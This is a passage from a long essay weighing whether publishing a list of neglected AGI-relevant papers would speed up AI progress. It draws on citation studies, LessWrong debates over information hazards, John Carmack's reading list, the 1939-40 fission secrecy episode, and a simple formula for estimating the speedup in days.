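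The two sets of agents ranked the papers in nearly the same order, so the popularity counts mostly strengthened preferences the agents already had. But Chupilkin ran a second experiment with 200 agents, in which some papers, chosen at random, started with five false selections. Agents chose these papers 60 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the other papers.

The false vote count therefore affected these AI agents more than a list or post affected people in any of the human studies. But the agents never had to read or use the papers they chose, so their choices had no consequences for them. They also saw only abstracts, and an agent that tested methods in code might soon drop a popular one that didn't work. Even so, a developer who tells agents to start from a well-known list could send thousands of them to the same 50 papers.

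A new list can also reach people through AI search soon after it goes online. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published posts online, then put questions to ten AI search tools for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5 percent cited the new posts. The posts covered general topics, and the researchers chose websites that these tools tend to cite, so the rate for a scientific list could be much lower. We also don't know whether AI search makes people use fewer sources overall. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) lists this as a question that still needs causal evidence.

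### Do people change what they work on?

Most of these studies measured reading or citing, and only one came close to measuring a change in the work itself:

| Study | Reading | Citing | Changing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and McFarland | No | Yes | No |
| Thompson and Hanley | Page views | Yes | Partly, through wording |
| Weissburg and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Dietrich | No | Yes | No |
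| Haque and Ginsparg | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chupilkin | Planned reading by AI agents | No | No |

Thompson and Hanley repeated their comparison for each part of the chemistry papers. The Wikipedia articles had their largest effect on introductions, where authors explain how their work relates to the rest of the field. The effect on methods sections was less than half as large and only weakly significant. Perhaps chemists use Wikipedia to write about their experiments but not to choose them.

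The study may also have ended too early to tell. It covered papers that came out three to nine months after the Wikipedia articles, and chemistry journals took about 11 weeks on average to get a paper online, so many of the authors must have planned their experiments before the articles existed. A longer study would have been difficult because other people kept editing the articles, making them less and less like the versions in the experiment.

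There is better evidence that access to knowledge can change what people work on. Thompson and Hanley describe research by Biasi and Moser on German textbooks that became easier for American researchers to get during the Second World War. The fields those books covered went on to produce more articles, patents and PhDs. But the Americans gained access to books that had been hard to obtain, whereas anyone can already download the papers on an AGI list. The list makes those papers easier to notice, which is a smaller change than making them available.

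It is therefore hard to say how many projects an AGI list would lead to. Suppose a neglected paper has 200 serious readers and the list brings it 50 percent more, about the same gain as from landing first in an arXiv listing by luck. If one reader in 100 starts a project because of the paper, the 100 extra readers would start one extra project. A list of 50 such papers would lead to 50 extra projects if every paper gained equally, but only about five if attention went mainly to five papers, as the work on Annual Reviews suggests it might. Nobody has measured the share of readers who start a project, and the estimate depends on that share as much as on the number of readers.

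That share is probably lower for chemists than for machine learning engineers, who can often try a method in a few days using code its inventors have released. It could also be lower for engineers at the leading AI companies, because they are already well informed and a manager has to approve the computing time their projects need.

The researcher could test part of this by choosing 100 suitable papers instead of 50, listing a random half, and checking a year later how many public projects had used each of the 100. Public code would show whether people had built on a paper or only mentioned it. The test would miss work inside companies, and it would require publishing the list before knowing whether that was safe.

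## Lists and surveys of AI progress whose risks were debated

Several people have published or shared something close to the list of 50 papers, and some of them argued in public about whether it was dangerous. Nobody measured the effects, so we can't learn from these cases how much a review speeds up AI. But we can see what the compilers feared, which arguments persuaded them to publish, and who seems to have used the results.

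### Woodside's list of AI speeding up AI research

In July 2022 Thomas Woodside posted *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He gave seven examples of AI helping people build better AI. For instance, neural networks running on Nvidia chips had helped design more efficient chips, and engineers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could presumably write AI software faster. Woodside thought people were wrong to describe AI self-improvement as a future event, although the existing kinds still relied on humans. He put the examples in a public spreadsheet and asked readers to send more.

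An earlier spreadsheet by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, inspired Woodside's list. She shared his list with DeepMind's safety researchers and on Twitter, then asked him what it was for. She thought it could help convince sceptics, forecast AI progress, or find ways to slow that progress. Woodside replied that he mostly wanted it for forecasting. The examples came from separate areas of research, and he didn't think the AI safety community was tracking them. He also hoped to persuade people with it, but probably only those who already cared about the risks of AI. He didn't want anyone to take up the kind of work it listed after seeing that it was possible.

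Krakovna judged that the list was not a significant information hazard because its examples were well known. She still thought caution was sensible and offered to delete her tweet, which hadn't attracted much interest. Woodside said there was no need and agreed that the examples were harmless in themselves. He worried that somebody might show the list to good machine learning researchers who weren't working on capabilities, such as people applying AI in another field, and tell them that AGI was coming soon.

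Krakovna's reason doesn't address that worry, because researchers who already know all seven examples could still be impressed to see them together and conclude that AGI is near. Krakovna herself hoped that researchers who had ignored safety because AGI seemed far away would react this way and start working on safety. The same message could therefore lead some people into safety research and others into capabilities research, and nobody knows which would happen more often.

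In December 2022, Woodside posted an update, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, with 11 results from that year. Six other people had sent him seven of them. In at least five, researchers used a language model's output to improve a language model, which Woodside said had become common. An engineer who had read only one of the papers might have missed this pattern. But eight of the 11 results came at least partly from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the engineers best placed to use the pattern worked at the companies creating it.

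The known users of the list are mostly people who write about AI risk. Later posts that link to the update include an analysis of how suddenly AI might take off and several discussions of when AGI will arrive. One reader planned to use the list as a reference when telling people about real cases of AI improving AI. However, the forum only shows links from its own pages and those of a related forum, so it would not show whether an engineer had got an idea from the spreadsheet.

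### The overhang post

Two years earlier, LessWrong users had argued more heatedly about a more ambitious post, *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), by Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London. An overhang is progress that is available cheaply because nobody has yet invested in getting it. Jones thought GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had announced in May, had revealed a large one.

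Using public figures, Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so he found it entirely plausible that one of them would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger. The computing could also become cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed a price about 40 times higher than the one he calculated for the best-value chips, though he doubted that anyone could reach that lower price in practice.

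Jones then considered what might stop such a project. A model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), but he thought the world's books alone contained more than that. Connecting 500,000 chips might be a serious problem, and several companies scaling up at once could use up Nvidia's supply. Jones had named the obstacles and judged how hard each would be to overcome, which made his post close to a short roadmap. He meant it as a warning to a forum of people worried about AI, but an executive could have read it as a case for investing.

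The first dispute about risk concerned a comment under the post. A reader had asked why Google, which invented the type of neural network used in GPT-3, hadn't already built something similar. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that Google Brain and DeepMind, both owned by Google's parent company, did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. The hypothesis is that fairly simple AI systems gain powerful abilities when developers make them much larger and train them with more data and computing power. Gwern wrote that OpenAI did believe it and was betting on it as a startup would, and that its rivals could easily afford to copy OpenAI but lacked the conviction.

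When someone offered to share this comment on the technology forum Hacker News, another reader questioned whether it should get so much attention. That reader saw OpenAI as more altruistic than most AI groups, and the comment as a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. Someone replied that technology executives didn't need a forum comment to wonder why a rival had something they lacked, because OpenAI had just started letting outside developers use GPT-3. Someone countered that companies often fail to act on obvious thoughts. For example, carmakers could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, yet they were slow to switch.

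The carmakers show why "they could have thought of it themselves" doesn't prove that a text is harmless. If a company can ignore an obvious idea for 15 years, a persuasive essay could lead it to act years sooner. But a company that slow to act may well ignore the essay too.

LessWrong's moderators then had to decide whether to "curate" Jones's post, which meant featuring it and sending it to more readers. One moderator was a little concerned that promoting the idea of an overhang might encourage AI companies to scale up their models without regard for safety. After discussing it with others, the moderator promoted the post. Jones asked why, and the moderator gave several reasons:

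- Open discussion of an overhang would help people coordinate if there was one.
- Many people in machine learning already held this view, so hiding one post would hardly reduce its spread.
- The next article to make the argument would probably say less about safety.
- Curation would mostly bring in readers who cared about safety, while the post was already popular on Hacker News and elsewhere.

These claims all concern the counterfactual effect, so they are more useful than Krakovna's point that the examples were public. The claim about readers seems the strongest, because curation did reach a different audience from Hacker News. The claim that many people already agreed is harder to reconcile with Gwern's comment that the leading labs other than OpenAI did not. Both could be right if many engineers believed in scaling but the people who controlled the budgets didn't. In that case, the post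 could have made a difference by reaching an executive, and the number of engineers who already agreed would be weak evidence about the risk.

Deciding one step at a time is also a problem. Jones posted his argument, others shared it on Hacker News, and by July 28 Slashdot had passed it on to readers of technology news in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* By the time the moderators considered the risk, they could reasonably say that their decision would add little, as can anyone who spreads a text that others have already shared. Only the author decides before the text is public, so discussing the risk is most useful then.

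Jones expected much larger projects within months, but this didn't happen. Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had publicized a model trained with close to 100 times the computing power of GPT-3. Jones agreed that his post now seemed "shrill". He still believed in the overhang, but said it was apparently much harder than he had thought to persuade people with large budgets to pay for such projects. He added that he was not unhappy about this. If his post was pushing executives to spend more, the effect was too small for him to notice.

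About two years after the post, Gwern wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously toward scaling since May 2020. We can't tell whether the post or the comment helped, because GPT-3 had come out two months before either of them and would have pushed the labs the same way. To separate their effects from GPT-3's, we would need to know what executives read and what they said about it in private. Jones reported that he had dropped everything to work on AI safety after GPT-3, and that he knew of nobody else who had done so.

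### Gwern's bibliography of scaling papers

Gwern also keeps a free public bibliography of research on scaling, which resembles the list of 50 papers much more than Jones's post does. It contains well over 100 papers, with sections on the GPT models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), theory and historical work. Most entries are only titles and links, but some include a short judgement. Gwern points out in one note how quickly Chinese researchers reproduced two of OpenAI's image models, and asks in another why a negative result from 2016 turned out to be wrong.

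The bibliography is not known to have caused a public dispute comparable to the one over Gwern's comment. This may be because fewer people noticed it, or because it didn't appear in a forum discussion. The two also differ in content. In the comment, Gwern told Google's labs, in effect, that they were making a mistake and that a rival was about to profit from it. The bibliography gives the evidence for scaling to readers who have already decided to look it up. It could save them days of searching, but it is written less to persuade them. Without data on who reads it, nobody can say whether it has sped up any particular project.

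### The reading list for John Carmack

John Carmack used a reading list to learn about AI and now runs Keen Technologies, a startup trying to build AGI. He is a programmer who helped create the video game *Doom* and later became chief technology officer of Oculus, a virtual reality company. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in early 2023, he said that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had given him a list of about 40 research papers and told him that if he really learned them all, he would know 90 percent of what mattered in AI. Carmack read them, and "it all started sorting out in my head."

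The order of events in Carmack's account suggests that the reading list served a choice he was already making, although the case resembles the feared one, in which a very capable engineer gets a short list of public papers and then starts an AGI company. About four years before the interview, he had spent a week alone with a computer and reference material, programming the basics of the field so that he could understand AI well enough to have a serious conversation with a researcher. Then Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, invited him to a conference where Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, tried to hire him. Carmack says this "planted the seed" for considering what part he could play in AI. He asked Sutskever for the reading list only after that.

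Carmack's reasons for committing to AGI also had little to do with the papers. He was unhappy with how Facebook (now Meta) was spending money on virtual reality, and his five-year contract from the sale of Oculus was ending. He stepped back from his job in late 2019 to focus on AGI. His company, Keen, raised $20 million in August 2022, and he left Meta that December.

The list may still have strengthened Carmack's resolve. He says that recent progress in AI came from a handful of relatively simple ideas, which made perfect sense once he understood them, and that AGI seems to be about half a dozen more insights away. He also believes that one person could write the code for it. If he had struggled through a badly chosen set of papers, he might have been less confident. But he says he usually enters a field by asking for a stack of everything he needs to know, so if Sutskever had refused, he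 would probably have asked someone else.

Carmack said in the interview that he might have "a couple percent chance" of achieving AGI. If the list saved him three months of study, and his success would bring AGI forward by those three months, the expected speedup is roughly 2 percent of 90 days, or about two days. The true figure is probably lower, because other companies might reach AGI at nearly the same time whether or not he succeeds. It would be higher if he would never have entered the field without the list, but his account gives little reason to think so.

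Carmack doesn't mention anyone worrying that the list might be dangerous. OpenAI was trying to recruit him, so it had good reason to want him well informed. The risk for OpenAI was that he would put that knowledge to use elsewhere, which he did.

Carmack's research then moved away from the mainstream work that the list presumably covered. He told Dallas Innovates that the big AI labs suffered from groupthink, and that he was looking at ideas from the 1970s to the 1990s that might have failed only because computers were too slow. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, supported a partnership between Carmack and its chief scientific adviser, Richard Sutton, who had led research in the field for decades. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot that Carmack used for experiments. It plays games on a real Atari console, using a camera and a mechanical joystick. Reading the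 standard papers may have helped him choose this path by showing him what others were already doing.

Sutskever never officially published the list, though Carmack said publicly that he had expected him to. A version with 27 items later spread online. *The 27 papers*, a post that shared it, says only that Sutskever "supposedly" gave it to Carmack, and calls it valuable whether or not the story is true. The list includes well-known explanations of standard methods, such as *The Annotated Transformer*, which engineers could find without help. At least one publisher has commissioned a book about the list, but the interest in it probably comes more from Sutskever's name than from anything surprising in the papers. Carmack remembered about 40 papers, so the public version may be incomplete or wrong, and we can't check whether the original included neglected work that mattered more to Sutskever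 than the famous papers.

### Levin and Maas's verdict on their own proposal

While Woodside and the LessWrong moderators were concerned with researchers and companies, Levin and Maas were more concerned that a government might start a crash programme to reach AGI, as large as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Each of those cost about 0.4 percent of American national income at its peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year for the United States in 2020.

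The "roadmap to the roadmap" included signs from the research itself and from the behaviour of people with inside knowledge. If scientists at a leading lab admit they wouldn't know how to use a much larger budget, AGI is probably not close. If a lab suddenly looks for far more money, or a government starts putting unexplained funds into AI companies, it may know something others don't.

Levin and Maas argued in a single sentence that openness was probably worth the information hazard. They thought its main benefit was that democratic governments could better judge whether an authoritarian rival had secretly begun a crash programme, and might then work together to stop it. A shared measure could also serve as a fire alarm, giving everyone time to take precautions.

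Their own argument gives a reason for more concern. If governments that think AGI is within reach rush to start before their rivals, a trusted public measure intended as a fire alarm could prompt them all to start at once, causing the race the proposal was meant to avoid.

Keeping assessments of AGI progress secret can also cause false alarms. Suppose that AGI is still far away and five governments each make a private assessment, with a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is close. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one government makes this mistake is about 41 percent. With one equally reliable public assessment, the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent, but all five governments would believe it. Openness therefore makes false alarms rarer but more dangerous. Whether it is better than secrecy depends on whether the public assessment is more accurate than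 the private ones, and on whether five governments racing by mistake would be much worse than one. Levin and Maas did not make this comparison, so their verdict is best read as a reasonable judgement about one kind of document.

One of Levin and Maas's signs appeared soon afterwards. In 2020 they observed that no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. In early 2023 Carmack said that some people had raised billions to pursue AGI. Investors had much more obvious reasons to fund AGI than a workshop paper, and nothing suggests that Levin and Maas's proposal led any company or government to spend more. But if an official used it in a secret assessment, the public would probably never find out.

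### GPT-3 showed something new

Woodside, Jones, Gwern and Sutskever all pointed to things that were already public, and Levin and Maas proposed a way to interpret them. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, by contrast, reported a new result. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes GPT-3 as more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Many people had expected diminishing returns from such a large increase in size, and most, including Gwern, were surprised when the benefits continued.

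We have better evidence that this result influenced other developers. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is a set of case studies of how organisations came to build models like GPT-3. It found that the main obstacle for most of them was a shortage of computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. DeepMind and Google had the computing power and the engineers, but seemed to be held back because they hadn't realised how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size. The study's best guess is that GPT-3's release sped up work at both companies.

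The study also ranked what helped developers build such models in these cases. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do came first, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. This supports part of the worry about reviews, since the attention that publicity drew seems to have mattered a great deal, even though publicity doesn't give anyone a new method.

But the publicity was about a working system that developers could try. The idea behind it had been public for years without having the same effect. Gwern's bibliography includes a 2017 paper reporting that performance improves predictably with scale, and OpenAI published its own measurements of this pattern for language models in January 2020. GPT-2, the previous model in the series, had also attracted a lot of attention. In early 2020, a reviewer could have listed all of this as evidence for scaling and been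 right. If Gwern was right about Google's labs, their leaders would probably have dismissed the list, because they continued to doubt scaling even when OpenAI showed them repeated working examples.

A demonstration also costs much more than a list. Levin and Maas cite an estimate of $12 million for the computing used to train GPT-3, more than twice Jones's figure. OpenAI risked wasting this money, and once the model worked, other companies could make the same investment with much less doubt. A list of public papers can't remove that doubt unless it includes a successful large-scale test that the reader has missed. Well-informed engineers at a leading lab would rarely miss such a test, but an investor or a government official easily could.

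## Fission research in 1939 and 1940: a review, then secrecy

In 1939, nuclear physicists had to decide what to publish about a dangerous technology. In late 1938, chemists in Germany had bombarded uranium with neutrons, uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei, and discovered a much lighter element among the products. The neutrons were splitting uranium nuclei in two, which physicists named fission. Each split releases a lot of energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which could run a power station or set off a bomb.

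Over the next year and a half, some physicists published reviews of fission research while others tried to stop their colleagues from publishing new results. We can therefore compare how useful the reviews and the new results were to people who might have wanted a bomb.

### Turner's review and its readers

The Princeton physicist Louis Turner published a review, "Nuclear Fission", in the January 1940 issue of *Reviews of Modern Physics* (Turner, 1940). It is much like an annotated version of the list of 50 papers. *Louis Turner’s Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (Ptak, 2013) reproduces its 133 numbered references. Of these, 29 date from 1934 to 1938 and 104 from 1939, or about nine a month in the field's first year.

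John Wheeler, who had published a theory of fission with Niels Bohr in 1939, later called Turner's review "great and timely". But there is little evidence that anyone building a bomb relied on it. Soviet physicists wrote their own reviews. Zel'dovich and Khariton (1940), *Деление и цепной распад урана* ("Fission and chain decay of uranium"), covered the field in 29 pages, with 85 references that don't include Turner's review. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, also wrote a survey in the early 1940s, which a journal reprinted as Kurchatov (1993), *Fission of heavy nuclei*. It cites the Soviet review but not Turner's. These physicists may have read Turner without citing him, but they could evidently collect the literature themselves.

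Turner is the best-documented beneficiary of his own review. His reading for it, together with new measurements from Columbia University, led him in May 1940 to an idea that pointed the way to plutonium. Something similar may have happened to Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission. In a review for the British Chemical Society, Frisch dismissed the possibility of a powerful bomb. Around February 1940, according to ANS's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen with a large amount of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Peierls had already published formulas for the smallest mass that could sustain a chain reaction, and together they worked out that a bomb was feasible.

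Both men were experts who might have had these ideas without writing a review. But whoever compiles a review has to read and compare all the papers, so they may learn more than any reader. The researcher with the list of 50 papers could publish the list and keep private any ideas that came from compiling it.

Turner's third reference, a 1934 paper by the chemist Ida Noddack, shows how little a listing can do for a neglected paper. Noddack suggested that heavy nuclei might break into several large pieces when neutrons hit them. She was right, but other scientists didn't take her paper seriously, and nobody demonstrated fission until four years later. In *Nuclear Fission and Transuranium Elements* (1988), Glenn Seaborg remembers reading her paper as a student at Berkeley. He read every article on the subject more than once, and in 1936 he gave a talk surveying the new elements that chemists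 thought they were making from uranium, but he still didn't realise that the uranium was splitting. When he heard about the discovery in January 1939, he walked the streets for hours, partly in disgust at having missed it.

A reviewer who recognised that Noddack was right and argued convincingly for her idea might have brought the discovery of fission forward by years. But even an able specialist could miss its importance, as Seaborg did when he knew of her paper and failed to see that she was right.

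### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction several years before anyone discovered fission. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he was considering at the time.

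In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, which to Fermi meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant preparing as if one would happen.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, and said he might send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*, but asked it to delay printing them.

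Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French team at the end of March with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, the editor of *Physical Review* was helping, and Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. The main thing still missing was Joliot's agreement.

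Joliot refused, and Weart, who used Joliot's papers and interviewed a member of his team, found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If rivals published first, the team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. Private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A news service had also wrongly reported that Americans had already published the French result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, attributes the refusal simply to a letter that *Physical Review* had printed, which was submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, an apparent leak helped persuade Joliot that it was too late.

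On April 22 *Nature* published his team's estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits it with prompting scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which then supported nuclear research.

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes the idea of a bomb as "common knowledge" in 1939, so silence about neutrons wouldn't have hidden it. Even specialists could learn important news from the press. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about fission in a newspaper during a haircut and left before the barber had finished. He and a colleague observed fission the next day.

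### What the physicists held back

Fermi helped provide the clearest case for secrecy. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. When Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

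Later, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured carbon's absorption and got more than twice Fermi's value, probably because of impurities in his graphite. German scientists gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Two members of Joliot's team, who had escaped to England, made a similar mistake, but their colleagues, unlike Bothe, could check the result against Fermi's. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That caution seems about right, since Germany would still have had to build a reactor and then a bomb.

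The Soviet review had identified the need for such a measurement without being able to supply it. It judged whether a chain reaction would grow by calculating how many new neutrons each neutron leads to:

new neutrons = ν × φ × θ

Here ν is the number of neutrons that each fission releases, φ is the share that slow down without being absorbed by uranium-238, the common form of uranium, and θ is the share of slowed neutrons that cause fission. The reaction can grow only if ν × φ × θ is above 1. For uranium mixed with ordinary water, the best value of φ × θ was 0.375, so with ν at 1.95 the product of all three was only 0.73.

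The review suggested replacing the ordinary water with a different moderator, or raising the share of uranium-235 to about 1.85 times its natural level. It compared possible moderators, including carbon, and noted that physicists needed better measurements of how many neutrons each one absorbs. It was in effect a roadmap, but anyone who followed it still had to make the measurements, and Bothe's error shows how easily they could get them wrong.

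Uranium-238 makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium, and slow neutrons don't split it. In May 1940, without doing any new experiments himself, Turner predicted that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in several steps, into a new element that would split easily. He wrote this up as a letter to *Physical Review* and asked Szilard whether to withhold it, though he thought the speculation was too wild to do any harm.

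Szilard saw, as Turner had not, that chemists could separate the new element, later named plutonium, from uranium far more easily than anyone could separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. At Szilard's request, Turner asked the journal to delay the letter. Weart calls the letter the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner hadn't realised this. Authors can badly misjudge the danger of their own ideas, so anyone compiling an AGI roadmap has a reason to ask others about its risks before posting it.

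### Breit's committee

On June 15, 1940, *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication, and their protests helped settle the argument in favor of secrecy.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already started to organize a review system. He asked journal editors by letter to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The members passed the papers around by mail, released those they thought harmless, and circulated sensitive ones only among selected scientists. Breit recalled that he described the committee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium (Weart 1975, *Gregory Breit*). He expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates,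 so authors wouldn't lose credit. The government took no part, but within a few weeks the committee controlled publication on fission throughout the United States.

After the war, the journal published the withheld papers, as agreed. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that the editor prepared for publication in March 1946. Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium in early 1941. Their publication was delayed by five years, but Seaborg and McMillan still shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

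### Flyorov notices the missing papers

The lack of publications was itself a clue to the secret work. In 1940, Georgy Flyorov and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, Flyorov got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, according to Scientific Russia's profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote to Stalin and recommended that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

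Other readers could have noticed too. Time magazine reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications and said that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

The evidence does not show that the missing papers started the Soviet bomb programme. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) called for military work on atomic energy a year before the missing papers prompted Flyorov to write to Stalin. Maslov was responding to recent published research, mostly from abroad, which his letter cited. Soviet intelligence also confirmed the Western work independently, and the army recalled Flyorov from the front only in 1943.

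Withholding the list of 50 AGI papers would leave no such gap, because nobody expects the list to be published. Readers would more easily notice if a progress tracker suddenly stopped covering one kind of result, and they might guess that those results had become important.

### A book made from public sources

After the war, a group of physicists wrote a book about fission that raised the same question as an AGI review. In its preface, quoted in Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they insisted that a physicist of any nationality could already learn everything in it from the official history and recent scientific papers. They sent it to McGraw-Hill in early 1946 and ran into trouble, partly because the law on atomic secrets was unclear. A different publisher, the Science Press, released the book as *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy* in 1948, according to *Partial Bibliography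 on Nuclear Fission and Transuranic Elements* (Ptak, 2015).

The preface also said that a physicist would need time to rework those sources with fission in mind. The book saved its readers that work, as a good review does. Whether the delay slowed anyone's weapons research is unknown.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The strongest evidence that secrecy mattered comes from the carbon measurement, a new result that no review of public papers could have contained. The French neutron estimate was also new, so neither is much evidence about the effect of a reading list. Turner's letter is more relevant, because he reached a dangerous conclusion largely by thinking about what others had published, and the author of an AGI roadmap could do the same. Turner's review is not known to have helped any bomb programme except through the idea he got from it. It appeared before Breit's committee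 existed, so the fact that nobody stopped it doesn't mean that physicists had judged reviews to be safe.

Secrecy was also much easier to organize in fission research than it would be in AI. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiments, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. Turner's review of the whole field of fission has 104 references from 1939, while the survey of ARC-AGI covers 80 papers about a single AI benchmark. AI researchers can also post their work online without an editor's permission.

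Physicists also knew what they were looking for. A chain reaction had to produce more neutrons than it used, so they could work out which measurements mattered and which to hide. AI researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so a committee like Breit's would find it much harder to pick out the few papers that brought it closer. Even with a clear goal, Turner, McMillan and Abelson all failed to see how important their own work was.

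The war also helped Breit. Szilard's plan failed in 1939, when France and the United States were still at peace and Joliot hoped to develop nuclear power, but Breit's succeeded as German troops were defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Today's AI companies are closer to Joliot's position, because each expects its rivals to go ahead if it holds back. They keep many results secret, but mainly to stay ahead of one another.

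## How far redirected researchers could bring AGI forward

Suppose the list of 50 papers does lead some researchers to change what they work on. It still might not bring AGI much closer, because thousands of other people are already working on AI capabilities. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the effect:

D = H × e × (N × q / L)

- D is the number of days by which the list brings AGI forward.
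- H is the number of days left until AGI without the list.
- e is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research labour grows by 1 percent.
- N is the number of researchers the list redirects.
- q is the usefulness each of them adds, where 1 is the usefulness of an average capabilities researcher.
- L is the number of capabilities researchers in the field.

The list increases the field's research labour by a fraction N × q / L. Multiplying this by e gives the increase in the speed of progress, and multiplying that by H gives the days saved, if the extra work continues until AGI arrives.

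In an example with invented numbers, AGI is three years away (H = 1,095 days), e is 0.5, and the field has 10,000 researchers. The list redirects 20 people who each add as much as an average researcher. Research labour grows by 0.2 percent, progress speeds up by 0.1 percent, and AGI arrives about 1.1 days sooner.

The value of q is easy to overestimate. A biologist who switches to AGI research and does it as well as the average researcher adds 1. An engineer who already works on capabilities and moves to a project that is 20 percent more useful adds only 0.2. Most people who could make good use of an AGI review already work in the field, so they are more like the engineer. If H, e and L stay the same, D varies like this:

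| Researchers redirected | q = 0.2 | q = 1 | q = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 1.4 days |
| 20 | 5.3 hours | 1.1 days | 5.5 days |
| 200 | 2.2 days | 11 days | 55 days |

The formula is only accurate for small changes, and a more exact calculation reduces the 55 days to about 51. To have an effect that large, a list would have to bring in 200 exceptional people who would otherwise have done something else. The earlier guess was that the list might lead to five to 50 extra projects. If each takes an average engineer three months, 50 projects would add 12.5 years of work to the 30,000 years of work that the field does in three years. That would bring AGI forward by about five and a half hours, or half an hour with five projects.

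The size of the field matters just as much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of researchers at the leading AI companies in the thousands. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of research on AI software, but that the vast majority aren't trying to improve the most capable systems. In the example, AGI would arrive 5.5 days sooner if the field had 2,000 researchers, and about 80 minutes sooner if it had 200,000.

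The field is also growing, so 20 people are a shrinking share of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that staff numbers at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If the whole field keeps growing that fast, D falls from 1.1 days to 8–11 hours.

AGI may also be less than three years away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If AGI is 390 days away, D is about 9 hours, because the list has less time to have an effect.

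### What limits the effect of extra researchers

We also need a realistic value for e. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

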